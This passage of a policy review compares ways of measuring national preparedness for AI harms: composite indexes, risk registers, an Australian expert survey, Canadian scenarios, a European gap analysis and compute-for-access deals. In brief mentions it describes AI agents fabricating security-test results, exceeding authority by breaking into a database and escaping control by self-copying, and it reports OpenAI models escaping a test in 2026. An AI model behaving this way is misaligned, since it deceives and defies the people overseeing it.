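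They tried the framework on Australia, using public data. For the chemical and biological half, they relied heavily on the Global Health Security Index, which rates 195 countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. They found no cyber security index with usable data beneath its overall score, so they assembled the cyber half from government reports, OECD surveys and other proxies. For example, they used the 1.8 million Australian developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as a proxy for security professionals, though most of those developers presumably do not work in security.

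Different proxies for the same thing conflicted. Australia ranked fifth in the world for health-system capacity on the health index, yet it had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an OECD average of 4.6. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, put Australia in the top tier of its cyber security index. But only 15% of Australian government entities met the required security practices in 2024, and 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees had suffered cyber incidents, compared with an OECD average of about 20%.

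The biggest difficulty was the lack of a baseline, as Gandhi and colleagues had not defined adequate resilience and had no matching data for other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, which can make a poor result look good. For example, Australia ranked second in the world for its oversight of dual-use research (research that could also help someone make a weapon), but it scored only 50% and did not require synthetic DNA to be screened before sale.

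The assessment of Australia has no overall score. An overall score would have counted some evidence twice, because Australia's perfect mark for communicating risks to the public appears under both coping and adaptive capacity. One entry is a B minus that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, gave Australia's response plan when comparing it with a NATO standard.

The trial still pointed to four areas for improvement:

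- medical stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies
- screening of chemical and biological purchases, and training for attacks
- government bodies' compliance with good cyber security practice
- the cyber security workforce

The evidence for the second and third is fairly concrete. DNA screening is missing, and only two of six Queensland hospitals in one survey had held chemical or biological training in the previous year. The workforce finding is weaker, since the number of GitHub users cannot show a shortage of security staff. Instead of relying on proxies, researchers can ask experts for ratings directly, as an Australian survey does.

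### Readiness to profit and readiness to withstand harm

Other organisations have built instruments with similar names but quite different purposes. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* covers 174 countries. Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC) produced *The National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric* (2026). The OECD (2026) offers governments a worksheet for its AI Policy Toolkit. A group of research institutes in Beijing produced the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025).

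| Instrument | What it measures | Who supplies the answers | Profit or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework of Gandhi and colleagues | Vulnerability and capacity in the face of cyber, chemical and biological attacks | Researchers using public data in the trial; officials or experts could also answer | Withstanding harm |
| IMF index | Conditions for adopting AI across the economy | Eight organisations' statistics and opinion surveys | Mostly profit |
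| GCSCC metric | How far a country has adapted its cyber security to AI | National officials, companies and academics, in discussions led by researchers | Withstanding harm |
| OECD worksheet | Which AI policies a government has in place | The government itself | Mostly profit |
| *Global Index for AI Safety* | Institutions, laws, research and diplomacy on AI safety | Researchers using public records and other organisations' data | Harm, measured mainly through activity |

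The IMF averages four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Each dimension is a simple average of min-max scores. The IMF lists ten entries under digital infrastructure and two under regulation, so if each entry counts once, a regulation indicator, such as the adaptability of a country's laws to digital business, has five times the weight of an infrastructure indicator, such as fixed telephone lines. The IMF also tried a statistical method that weights indicators by how they vary together, and got equivalent results. This suggests that the scores don't depend much on the choice of weights, but it doesn't show that the IMF chose the right indicators.

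Most of those indicators describe good conditions for business, such as fast internet, reliable post, low tariffs and wages that employers can set freely. The IMF also includes secure internet servers and social protection, which would help people who lose their jobs, but it includes nothing on backups, incident response or emergency planning. It acknowledges that centralised wage bargaining, which lowers a country's score, may protect workers and encourage retraining.

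The IMF advises against using the index to rank countries, partly because several indicators measure people's perceptions, but journalists do so anyway. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that India ranked 72nd and China 31st, with Singapore, Denmark and the United States among the highest scorers. China's rank makes sense only because the index measures countries' readiness to adopt AI, not their ability to invent it.

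A country's score is also linked to its past development. In the World Bank paper *Beyond the AI Divide*, Mandon (2025) tested 67 possible predictors of the IMF score. Life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 were among the best. Governments therefore have limited ability to raise their scores quickly. Mandon suggests comparing countries with others of similar economic complexity, meaning the range and sophistication of their exports and research. By that standard, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands and Singapore do better than expected, as do Ghana and Rwanda among poorer countries.

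The GCSCC metric comes much closer to what a hospital or a power company would need. The centre consulted over 200 experts during a two-year project and settled on 59 indicators in ten areas, from crisis planning and policing to insurance and defence. They cover, for example, whether national crisis plans account for AI-related risks and whether regulators have considered the security implications of depending on AI from abroad and on a few suppliers. Many of the indicators concern whether officials have considered an issue, so a country could satisfy them with meetings and reports. The document gives no formula for an overall score.

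Mongolia hosted the first pilot in February 2025. Researchers led discussions with people from different sectors, wrote a report on the country's readiness and sent recommendations to the government. GCSCC's *Reviewing the Impacts of National AI Readiness Assessments* describes what participants and partners told the centre over the following 12 months. They said that Mongolians had begun to talk more concretely about the risks of relying on external AI services, and that the exercise had made AI a higher political priority. The government was also drafting a national AI strategy. The centre was reviewing its own work and did not compare Mongolia with a similar country that skipped the exercise. The testimonials are reasonable evidence that the pilot influenced discussion, but they do not show whether Mongolia would now cope better with an attack.

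The OECD worksheet for officials contains about 85 questions in six policy areas: governance, research and investment, energy and compute, data, adoption, and education. Most are about promoting AI, for example through tax incentives, help for start-ups, and lessons in schools. A handful concern incident reporting, national security risks, AI agents, attacks on AI systems, and the ability to switch suppliers.

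For each question on the worksheet, officials tick "No / Don't know", "Planned", "In progress" or "Yes / Implemented". A government that has no incident reporting system gives the same answer as one that does not know whether it has one. Adding up the ticks would be unwise, because a "yes" is not always good. On one question, it means that legal barriers restrict companies' access to cloud computing. The worksheet is more useful as a list of topics for ministries to discuss. Demand for such exercises is high. *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 national AI assessments by the UN Development Programme (UNDP), which had ten more under way.

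The *Global Index for AI Safety* scores 40 countries on six pillars: the governance environment, national institutions, laws and other instruments, research, international participation, and planning for existential risks from AI. The United States came first with 76.0 out of 100, Britain second with 74.6 and China third with 72.7. Australia scored 49.3, the Netherlands 40.2, the United Arab Emirates 26.4 and New Zealand 25.9.

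Denmark, one of the IMF's highest scorers, came 37th of 40. It had no national AI safety institute and had taken part in none of the ten international initiatives that the researchers counted. Argentina had joined none of them either but came 13th. The researchers counted its government unit for using AI against crime as a safety institution, which apparently helped its ranking. Neither country's rank is much help in estimating how long a hospital there would be out of action after an attack.

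Two of the pillars have particular problems. In the existential risk pillar, the researchers found no government with a plan, so every country scored zero on the 60% that assesses governments. They based the other 40% on an outside organisation's grades for six AI companies in the United States, Britain and China, so countries without one of these companies could not earn those points. In the governance environment pillar, a country loses points for AI incidents in an OECD database of news reports. The database held about 22 times as many incidents for 2024 as for 2022, and part of that rise probably reflects journalists' growing interest in AI. Countries with a large and free press may therefore look more dangerous than they are.

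### How far the indexes agree

Indexes that measure the same quality well should give countries similar scores. *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) compared five AI and digital indexes and found an average correlation of 0.47, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Adding two newer indexes on governance and responsible AI lowered the average to 0.33. Estonia ranked fifth on the IMF's index but 32nd on Tortoise Media's, which rewards start-ups, talent and investment.

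The indexes disagree partly because they differ in purpose, date and countries covered. But even their innovation and research components, which six of the seven have, had an average correlation of only 0.58. The IMF's index and the consultancy Oxford Insights' index of governments' readiness to use AI matched most closely, with a correlation of 0.93. This could mean that both measure AI readiness well, or that both mostly measure how rich and well run a country is. The CNAS Sovereign AI Index instead tracks what governments are building.

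Levy Yeyati also warns that governments "invest for the index" by publishing strategies, chasing patents or opening showcase institutes. The paper gives little direct evidence of how often this happens, but governments do have an incentive to do it, because a new institute raises a country's score on a safety index within a year and tested hospital backups never count towards it.

### Testing an index against outcomes

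Nobody appears to have tested whether countries that score well on any of these five instruments suffer less harm from AI. The closest test of benefits is from the Milken Institute, which found that its scores for countries' institutions accounted for about 72% of the variation in how many businesses used AI beyond a basic level. Those scores come from a general index of business conditions, and this correlation cannot separate the effect of good institutions from that of the wealth that usually accompanies them.

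Public health offers a better test, because the Global Health Security Index came out in October 2019, a few months before Covid spread around the world. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that neither of two leading preparedness scores correlated well with deaths early in the pandemic. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed major EU countries and Britain for longer. At first, countries with higher scores had more Covid deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 the relationship had disappeared, and by July 2021 it had reversed (−0.55).

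Well-prepared countries may have looked worse at first because they detected and counted more of their deaths. They also tend to have older populations. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. They used estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 to address undercounting. To adjust for age, they divided each country's figure by the number of Covid deaths expected if each age group had died at the American rate. The correlation between excess deaths and the index was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it, meaning that better-prepared countries tended to have lower mortality once age was taken into account.

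That moderate relationship accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries. The "risk environment" component, which covers political stability, infrastructure and government effectiveness, had the strongest link (−0.59). Rehearsing response plans had no statistically significant link with deaths. The main result held when Ledesma and colleagues took national income into account, but not when they used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Some of the researchers also work for the organisation behind the index.

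Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, cast more doubt on the index. Across 59 countries, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Within advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was weaker and not statistically significant in most years. They conclude that the index mainly reflects a country's general capacity. The study suggests that the score helps little in predicting which of two similarly rich countries will do better. However, splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect, so the study does not prove that preparedness was useless.

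The PHCC, a New Zealand public health organisation, reports that higher scores on the index strongly predicted lower excess mortality in non-island countries but had no meaningful relationship with it in islands. This matters for the Australian trial because it took much of its chemical and biological evidence from the index, and Boyd and Wilson class Australia as an island. Australia's closed border probably did more to protect it in 2020 than the strengths that the index records.

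In *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) defend such indexes on different grounds. They argue that officials need them to find gaps and direct money, and that laboratories and stockpiles are necessary even though poor leadership or public distrust can waste them. On this view, the Australian trial was worthwhile because it showed that DNA screening was missing, regardless of Australia's rank. This argument supports individual indicators that have a clear purpose. It supports a headline score much less, because an arithmetic mean lets a high score on one necessary condition offset a low score on another.

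A fair test of AI preparedness scores would compare countries with similar incomes, using scores from before an attack and records of what happened afterwards, such as how many days hospitals or payment systems were down. Gandhi and colleagues call for the incident monitoring that such a test would require, but they found no documented government use of AI incident databases in Australia.

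## Expert ratings, risk registers and scenario exercises

Serious harm from AI is too new for governments to calculate its likely frequency from past records, as insurers do for house fires, so they have to rely on structured judgement. A government can add AI to its national risk register, the list of emergencies it plans for, or ask experts to rate particular threats. It can also work through scenarios of how AI might develop, or carry out a gap analysis, which compares what the country has with what it would need.

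### How a national risk assessment works

The UK Government published its latest register, the *National Risk Register 2026*, in July 2026. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. For each one, officials first write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding very unlikely extremes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes one of the new scenarios, in which an attacker gets into the systems that run a water company's equipment and installs destructive malware, leaving the company unable to see or control its own plant. Recovery could take several months, and some people would die.

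Officials then estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for deliberate attacks, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. They use data and modelling for accidents and natural hazards. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intentions against their capability and the vulnerability of the targets, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which describes the 2023 edition. The result falls into one of five likelihood bands: below 0.2% scores 1, 0.2 to 1% scores 2, 1 to 5% scores 3, 5 to 25% scores 4, and above 25% scores 5.

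Officials also score impact from 1 to 5, considering seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international order. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the most severe consequences mainly determine the overall score. Leaving the environment unharmed would therefore not lower the score of a water attack that killed many people, although it might if officials averaged across the kinds of harm.

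The last step is to plot likelihood against impact on a matrix. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen has a likelihood score of 4 and an impact score of 5. A national power outage has the same impact score but a low likelihood. Both scales are logarithmic, so the probabilities in each likelihood band are roughly five times as high as those in the band below.

### Why the time period matters

If a hazard has a chance p of happening in any one year, and the years are independent of each other, its chance of happening at least once in n years is:

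```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

An event with a 2% annual chance has a 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%, chance of happening at least once in five years and a 1 − 0.98^2, or about 4%, chance in two. On the British scale, an accident this likely, assessed over five years, would score 4, and a deliberate attack, assessed over two, would score 3. They would sit in different columns of the matrix despite being equally likely in any given year.

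The formula also assumes that the annual chance stays the same, which is doubtful for AI. Suppose the chance of a serious AI-enabled attack is 1% in the first year and doubles every year as models improve. The chance is then 3% over two years, which scores 3, and 28% over five years, which scores 5. A two-year assessment would be accurate for that period but could mislead a minister deciding whether to start training security specialists who will qualify in year four.

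### Australia's AI Legislation Stress Test

Australia has no national risk assessment of its own. In August 2025 Good Ancestors, an Australian charity concerned with the long-term future, applied the British method to AI there. Its AI Legislation Stress Test surveyed 64 people with expertise in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. They assessed five threats, which Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025) defines in a submission to the Australian government:

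- Unreliable agent actions: an AI agent fails at its task and causes harm, for example by inventing the results of a security test.
- Unauthorised agent actions: a competent agent exceeds its authority, for example by breaking into a confidential database to do market research.
- Open-weight misuse: someone removes the safety features from a downloadable model and uses it maliciously.
- Access to dangerous capabilities: a model gives people specialist knowledge, such as how to carry out advanced cyberattacks or make biological weapons.
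- Loss of control: an AI system escapes human control, for example by copying or repeatedly improving itself.

Survey respondents estimated how likely each threat was to cause "moderate" or greater harm in Australia within five years. Moderate harm meant more than nine deaths, more than 18 casualties or more than A$20 million in costs. In a separate question, respondents estimated how severe the harm would be if it happened.

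Experts rated open-weight misuse and unreliable agents the most likely risks, with a median rating of "likely or probable", which means 55 to 75% on the scale British intelligence analysts use. They put the likelihood of access to dangerous capabilities at 40 to 50% and made it their top priority for policy. They expected it to cause 201 to 1,000 deaths or 2 to 20 billion dollars of damage a year, and 42% expected more. They rated loss of control the least likely, at 10 to 20%, but its median severity was "catastrophic", meaning more than 1,000 deaths or more than 20 billion dollars in costs.

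Of the experts, 93% considered the government's current measures inadequate for loss of control, 86% for open-weight misuse and 80% for unauthorised agent actions. The lowest share for any threat was 78%.

These percentages depend on who answered. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), the press release for the study, describes the experts as coming from top universities, law firms and AI labs, but does not explain how the organisers chose them. Good Ancestors helps organise Australians for AI Safety and wants an Australian AI Act, so it may have reached mainly people who were already worried. The contributors named in the press release include one organisation's head of AI safety and an AI governance researcher at another. The results show the views of 64 informed people, who may not represent AI experts in general.

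The experts were also better placed to answer some questions than others. Lawyers and policy specialists could work out which regulator was responsible for what. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article by the organisers in The Strategist, points out that Australia has regulators for AI in medical devices and in aviation, but none responsible for the risks of general-purpose models. This is the most solid result of the exercise, and anyone can check it without estimating a probability. For loss of control, the experts had no record of past cases to base an estimate on, as the survey came almost a year before OpenAI's models escaped from a test and reached Hugging Face.

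The threshold for moderate harm is low. One large cyberattack can cost a country more than 20 million dollars, so the claim that misuse of open-weight models will probably do that much damage in five years is fairly modest.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had a more careful design. It is a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The 272 participants rated likelihood and severity only for risks within their expertise. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, they put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. Examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars in losses, while the Australian category starts at just over 1,000 deaths.

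The Delphi results make it less likely that the Australian results merely reflect an unusual group of people, although researchers who specialise in a risk may also overrate it. The participants disagreed about what to worry about most. When each could pick three top concerns from the whole list, the most popular choice was weapons and cyberattacks, with only 26.8%.

### Is losing control of AI as serious as a pandemic?

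The Australian study's organisers argue in The Strategist that loss of control of AI is comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. The figures appear similar. The British government gives a pandemic a 5 to 25% chance over five years and the highest impact score, and the Australian experts gave loss of control a 10 to 20% chance over the same period and the highest severity rating.

But the British figure is the chance of the full worst-case scenario, in which up to half the population falls ill, while the Australian figure is the chance of at least moderate harm, which would include an incident that killed ten people. The organisers did not ask what share of these incidents would become catastrophic, so the chance of a catastrophe cannot be calculated from the Australian figure alone. If half of them did, the chance would be 5 to 10%, still in the same British band as a pandemic.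 If one in ten did, it would be 1 to 2%, one band lower.

The impact scores are also hard to compare, because the top category, 5, has no upper limit. A pandemic that made more than 30 million people in Britain ill would score 5, and so would an AI incident that killed 1,500 people.

The organisers also rank all five AI threats above traditional ones such as terrorist attacks on public transport, but Britain assesses attacks over two years, while the Australian survey used five years for every threat. If the annual chance is constant, the 40 to 50% chance over five years for access to dangerous capabilities becomes about 18 to 24% over two. That would move it from the top British likelihood band to the one below, even before correcting for the low threshold of harm. The survey gives good reason to include AI in a national risk assessment, but is weak evidence of where it should rank.

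### How governments' own registers treat AI

The British government treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life, as climate change does. AI has no place of its own on the matrix. Only acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, are scored for likelihood and impact. The government's 2025 *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 chronic risks using literature reviews and workshops about the future, because officials consider probabilities less useful for systemic, lasting risks.

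The entry on AI discusses job losses, falling income tax receipts, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons, but not loss of control. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) replied that the science department's separate AI risk register included them. Jarvis gave no likelihood or impact rating.

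AI does affect the ratings of other risks, because the officials responsible for each acute risk have to show how chronic risks such as AI could make it worse. The 2026 edition also added attacks on water infrastructure, two kinds of disruption to data infrastructure, and "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024.

This approach makes sense where AI strengthens a familiar threat, since a hospital needs the same backups whether or not the attacker used a model. It is less suitable for sudden events that only AI can cause. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 was a discrete event that needed an urgent response, so a more harmful escape would meet the government's definition of an acute risk.

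Boyd and Wilson criticised New Zealand's 2025 risk register, and the long-term briefing that contains it, for leaving out global catastrophes. The omission matters for AI because a government that does not plan for a collapse of trade will be unprepared for one, whether AI or something else causes it. Britain's register includes at least one such catastrophe, a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve Britain or its allies. Boyd and Wilson have also argued that governments rarely justify the time periods and scenarios they choose for risk assessments, even though these choices can change how risks rank.

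Switzerland's civil protection office analysed 44 hazards, not including AI, in its 2020 national assessment and ranked a prolonged winter electricity shortage as the greatest risk. The office estimates how often accidents and natural hazards will recur, but rates deliberate attacks only by how plausible they are. Rating AI misuse by plausibility would be more honest than giving it a precise percentage, but it would make AI harder to compare with floods or pandemics when setting a budget.

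### The Canadian scenario workshop

Officials can rate a risk only if they can describe the event. When they do not know what AI will be able to do in five years, they can instead imagine several futures and work out what each would require. On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a scenario exercise in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

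In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe how the organisers built the scenarios from three uncertainties: how far AI would advance by 2030, whether people could reliably control it, and whether the frontier would have many developers, two or one. They considered five possibilities for AI progress, ranging from a stall to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at most or all cognitive tasks. The three uncertainties gave 30 combinations, from which the organisers chose five scenarios.

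| Scenario for 2030 | State of AI | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2025, but easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced and mostly controllable, but below human level on some tasks | Economic upheaval, and people gradually losing influence over decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
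| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast AI-driven war | International cooperation to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | International cooperation to make sure it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction | International cooperation to prevent its development |

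The organisers favoured extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. They included controllable superintelligence, which they thought highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it. Three of the five scenarios therefore involve superintelligence, but that proportion is not an estimate of its probability.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for a government to have no plan. British practice partly supports them. A 5% chance is the boundary between likelihood scores 3 and 4 on Britain's risk scale, and Britain already plans for a national power outage that it considers unlikely. Their argument justifies having a plan, but not any particular level of spending on it.

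Officials can test a policy by asking whether it would still help in each scenario. Offline backups for hospitals would be worth having in the stall and precipice scenarios, and probably during a war between AI powers, but they would be little use against a rogue superintelligence. The suggested response to all three superintelligence scenarios is international cooperation, which Canada cannot bring about alone. If the leading AI powers refuse to cooperate, Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose that other governments prepare agreements those powers could join later.

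The three uncertainties all concern AI systems and the companies or states that develop them. A Canadian official would also need to know what happens if the country loses access to American models, or if its hospitals are badly defended. These conditions do not vary across the 30 combinations, although Cass-Beggs and da Mota encourage readers to add other variables.

Scenarios can also become outdated quickly. By late 2026, AI had advanced well beyond its March 2025 level, so the stall can no longer happen as the organisers first described it. In Britain, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updated scenarios that officials developed in 2023 but did not publish until April 2025. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) reports that the new set ranges from slower progress with less disruption than expected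 to a take-off with strong growth, widespread job losses and severe risks.

### Europe's preparedness for AGI

Negele and colleagues carried out a gap analysis for RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They asked whether Europe is ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. They judged that it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. Between July and November 2025 they reviewed about 300 publications and used them to assess three aspects of preparedness:

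- strategic awareness, or whether governments can follow frontier AI and understand its consequences
- competitive positioning and leverage, or whether Europe has the resources to develop AI and anything to bargain with
- the robustness of current policies, or whether they are clear, well funded, coordinated and easy to change

They found a wide gap in awareness between Britain and the rest of Europe. Britain's AI Security Institute started with £100 million, and by informed estimates at least 300 people work on AI policy and awareness in the institute and its parent department. The EU's AI Office started with €46 million, although it covers a much larger area and can regulate developers. It cannot work on defence or national security, which remain the responsibility of member states. France has combined existing bodies into a national AI institute. Germany has AI experts scattered across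 its ministries but no equivalent institute.

Europe's resources were also limited. Its AI models were 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones, and EU start-ups received 6% of global AI venture funding. ASML's chip-making machines give Europe some leverage in theory, but Negele and colleagues think geopolitical sensitivities limit its use. The EU's AI programmes had become more ambitious, but responsibility for them was split between several Commission departments and the member states.

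They concluded that Europe was not adequately prepared. They recommended that the president of the European Commission order an "AGI Preparedness Report", rather than proposing a full set of policies themselves. The report would be modelled on the 2024 report on EU competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. A politically influential and technically credible person would lead a strong team and finish the report within months. It would address how Europe can benefit economically while staying sovereign, how its societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can strengthen international stability. It would also specify which AI capabilities Europe can buy from partners and which it must control itself.

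This caution is sensible, since Negele and colleagues point out that investing too early could be as damaging as failing to secure access. But another report would also delay decisions. Germany can hire people who can test AI models without waiting for a European strategy, and Negele and colleagues themselves consider awareness one of the easier gaps to close.

The analysis is a limited measure of preparedness. It shows that Europe has less than Britain, the United States or China, but not how much would be enough. Whether a budget of €46 million is adequate, for example, depends on its purpose. The core review covered only publications in English, so it may have missed work by governments that publish in French, German or Polish. Negele and colleagues also looked mainly at the content of EU strategies and acknowledged that implementation may matter just as much.

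### What a minister can learn from each method

Composite indices compare countries on chosen statistics. Expert ratings, risk registers and scenario exercises are used to answer different questions, and a minister who relied on only one method could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

| Method | What a minister can learn | What a minister cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| National risk register | Which defined emergencies deserve attention first, and which need the same stockpiles or response teams | How serious a risk is if officials left it out or called it chronic |
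| Expert survey | What informed people expect, how far they disagree and where they see gaps in the law | The true probability of an event with no track record |
| Scenario exercise | Which policies would work in several futures and which depend on one forecast | Which future is most likely, or how much to spend on each |
| Gap analysis | Which staff, powers, equipment or plans are missing | Whether filling the gaps would prevent harm, unless someone tests it |

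A health minister might want to know whether hospitals could cope if a foreign supplier withdrew the AI model that helps read their scans. Officials could use a scenario exercise to raise the possibility, then write a reasonable worst case, such as six weeks without the model during a winter flu epidemic. Radiologists could estimate how many diagnoses would be late, and officials could count the available staff and substitute models in a gap analysis. The chance of a withdrawal would still be a rough guess, but a hospital could check the other estimates by switching the model off for a day.

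## The case for aligning with a leading power and bargaining for access

A government whose hospitals cannot manage without a foreign AI model needs a way to keep that model available. It can align with the country that controls the best models, usually the United States, and bargain for access on terms that would be damaging to break. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, has developed this argument in the most detail. He and three colleagues wrote *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026) for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The paper urges Washington to sign up treaty allies and undecided countries in the Global South before China can make them a credible offer.

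Chatham House is less committed to alignment. Its paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) presents it as one of four pathways, alongside specialising in one part of the supply chain, pooling resources with other countries, and hedging between suppliers.

### Why import frontier AI

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht assumes that frontier AI will become a basic input to the economy, public administration and defence. He thinks good AI may not be enough, because firms and states compete with others who might have better. A parts manufacturer using last year's model could lose orders to a foreign rival using this year's. Regulators could be overwhelmed by AI-written filings unless they had comparable systems to process them. Criminals and hostile states will attack with stolen models, or with open-weight ones nearly as good as the best.

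Leicht claims only decent odds for this. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he accepted that a lead of a few months may matter little when a new product takes two years to manufacture. But he expects countries without frontier models to do badly by default, because "they capture all the risk that comes from these models going through society" and few of the benefits.

Leicht also believes that other countries cannot realistically build such models, because they lack the chips, the talent, and an AI company with enough revenue to pay for the next generation. He estimates that a serious attempt by a coalition of democracies would cost about 500 billion dollars over four years. He is more worried about governments that put a few hundred million into a national developer and then wait. Such projects fail slowly, and ministers who have backed one are tempted to make public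 bodies use its products. Leicht complains that French civil servants start meetings by struggling with a homegrown substitute for Zoom, then give up and use the phone.

Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that ordinary purchases are not secure either. Microsoft could sell another copy of its software abroad at almost no extra cost, but every new user of a frontier model needs chips that could be serving someone else. Efficiency gains make last year's model cheap, while the newest one has tended to cost more than the one before it. Developers also hold models back for security reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos, a model very good at finding software flaws, only to a small group of mainly American companies, and OpenAI then restricted a similar model.

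If all this is right, the sensible course is to import frontier AI under long-term agreements between governments and developers. Leicht describes the aim as "guaranteeing redundant supply to both your government and your economy". The argument holds only if those guarantees are available at a price a middle power can pay.

### Hosting data centres in return for access

Leicht's main proposal is compute-for-access, in which a country hosts data centres and receives guaranteed use of frontier models. As he described it to 80,000 Hours and in *Cut Off*, it would work roughly as follows:

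1. The host country offers a site, electricity and quick permits, so that a company can build about one gigawatt of capacity within one to two years.
2. An American AI developer uses the data centre for inference, which eases its shortage of computing power and spreads its political and physical risks beyond the United States.
3. In return, the developer promises "access parity" in writing. Any model it sells on the American market must also go on sale in the host country.
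4. The host ties its cheap electricity, or the power supply itself, to that promise.
5. If Washington considers restricting exports, the companies that have paid for data centres abroad lobby for an exemption.

Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* puts the cost of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi at 30 billion dollars. If a developer broke its promise, the host could cut the power and leave it with an expensive building it couldn't use. But the host would also hurt itself, because its own hospitals and companies use the data centre. AI chips lose value within a few years, so the threat weakens unless the developer keeps investing. And a developer may have to obey a legal order from Washington, whatever it has promised abroad.

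Leicht's proposal covers only the ordinary commercial market. Governments that want restricted models, such as those for finding software flaws, would also have to persuade Washington that they can keep these models safe. South Korean companies, for example, would probably have to meet American cybersecurity standards and show that they had no worrying ties to China.

Leicht advises countries to make these deals with companies, because Washington tends to bring unrelated disputes into technology agreements. Britain signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States in 2025, and that December American negotiators brought up food safety standards. But Leicht's own examples suggest that companies can be unreliable too. OpenAI backed away from its part of the British plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices, and partly withdrew from a Norwegian data centre project that Microsoft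 then took over. When he gave the interview in June 2026, Leicht knew of no deal that guaranteed access to frontier models.

### Protection against price rises, shortages and cut-offs

A supplier can take advantage of a dependent customer in several ways, and Leicht thinks governments waste money when they prepare for the wrong one. For example, building a national AI model is an expensive way to deal with a price rise, and being able to change suppliers helps little if Washington stops all exports.

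| Danger | What the supplier does | What the importer can arrange beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharging | Raises prices or keeps the best version back | Contracts and software that make it easy to switch models |
| Squeezed supply | Diverts scarce computing power to its own training runs or to customers at home | Inference from several companies and countries, with some capacity at home |
| Complete cut-off | Ends access | Secure domestic data centres for national security work, and a weaker allied developer to fall back on |

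Leicht accepts that no country that imports AI can entirely remove the risk of being cut off. Countries cannot stockpile AI capability as they can oil, and an economy that relied entirely on its own second-best systems in peacetime would be poorer by the time a crisis came. He suggests that European countries could share the French developer Mistral as a fallback, which might also help keep it in business.

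### Becoming costly to cut off

A country is safer if its AI supplier would lose something by cutting it off. In an earlier essay on middle powers, Leicht recommends concentrating on bottlenecks, meaning goods and skills that stay scarce as AI becomes cheap. They include chip-making equipment, robots, industrial data and factories that can turn a model's designs into products.

He treats AI as a multiplier of what a country can already make. Suppose China's factories can produce 150 units of some military good and American factories 100. To match China's output, American AI would have to multiply production 1.5 times as much as Chinese AI does. If German and Japanese factories added 50 units, equally good AI would be enough. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* likewise concludes that the United States can match China's scale only as part of a coalition. That gives the United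 States a reason to want productive allies, but it doesn't follow that they would get access to AI in return for their help.

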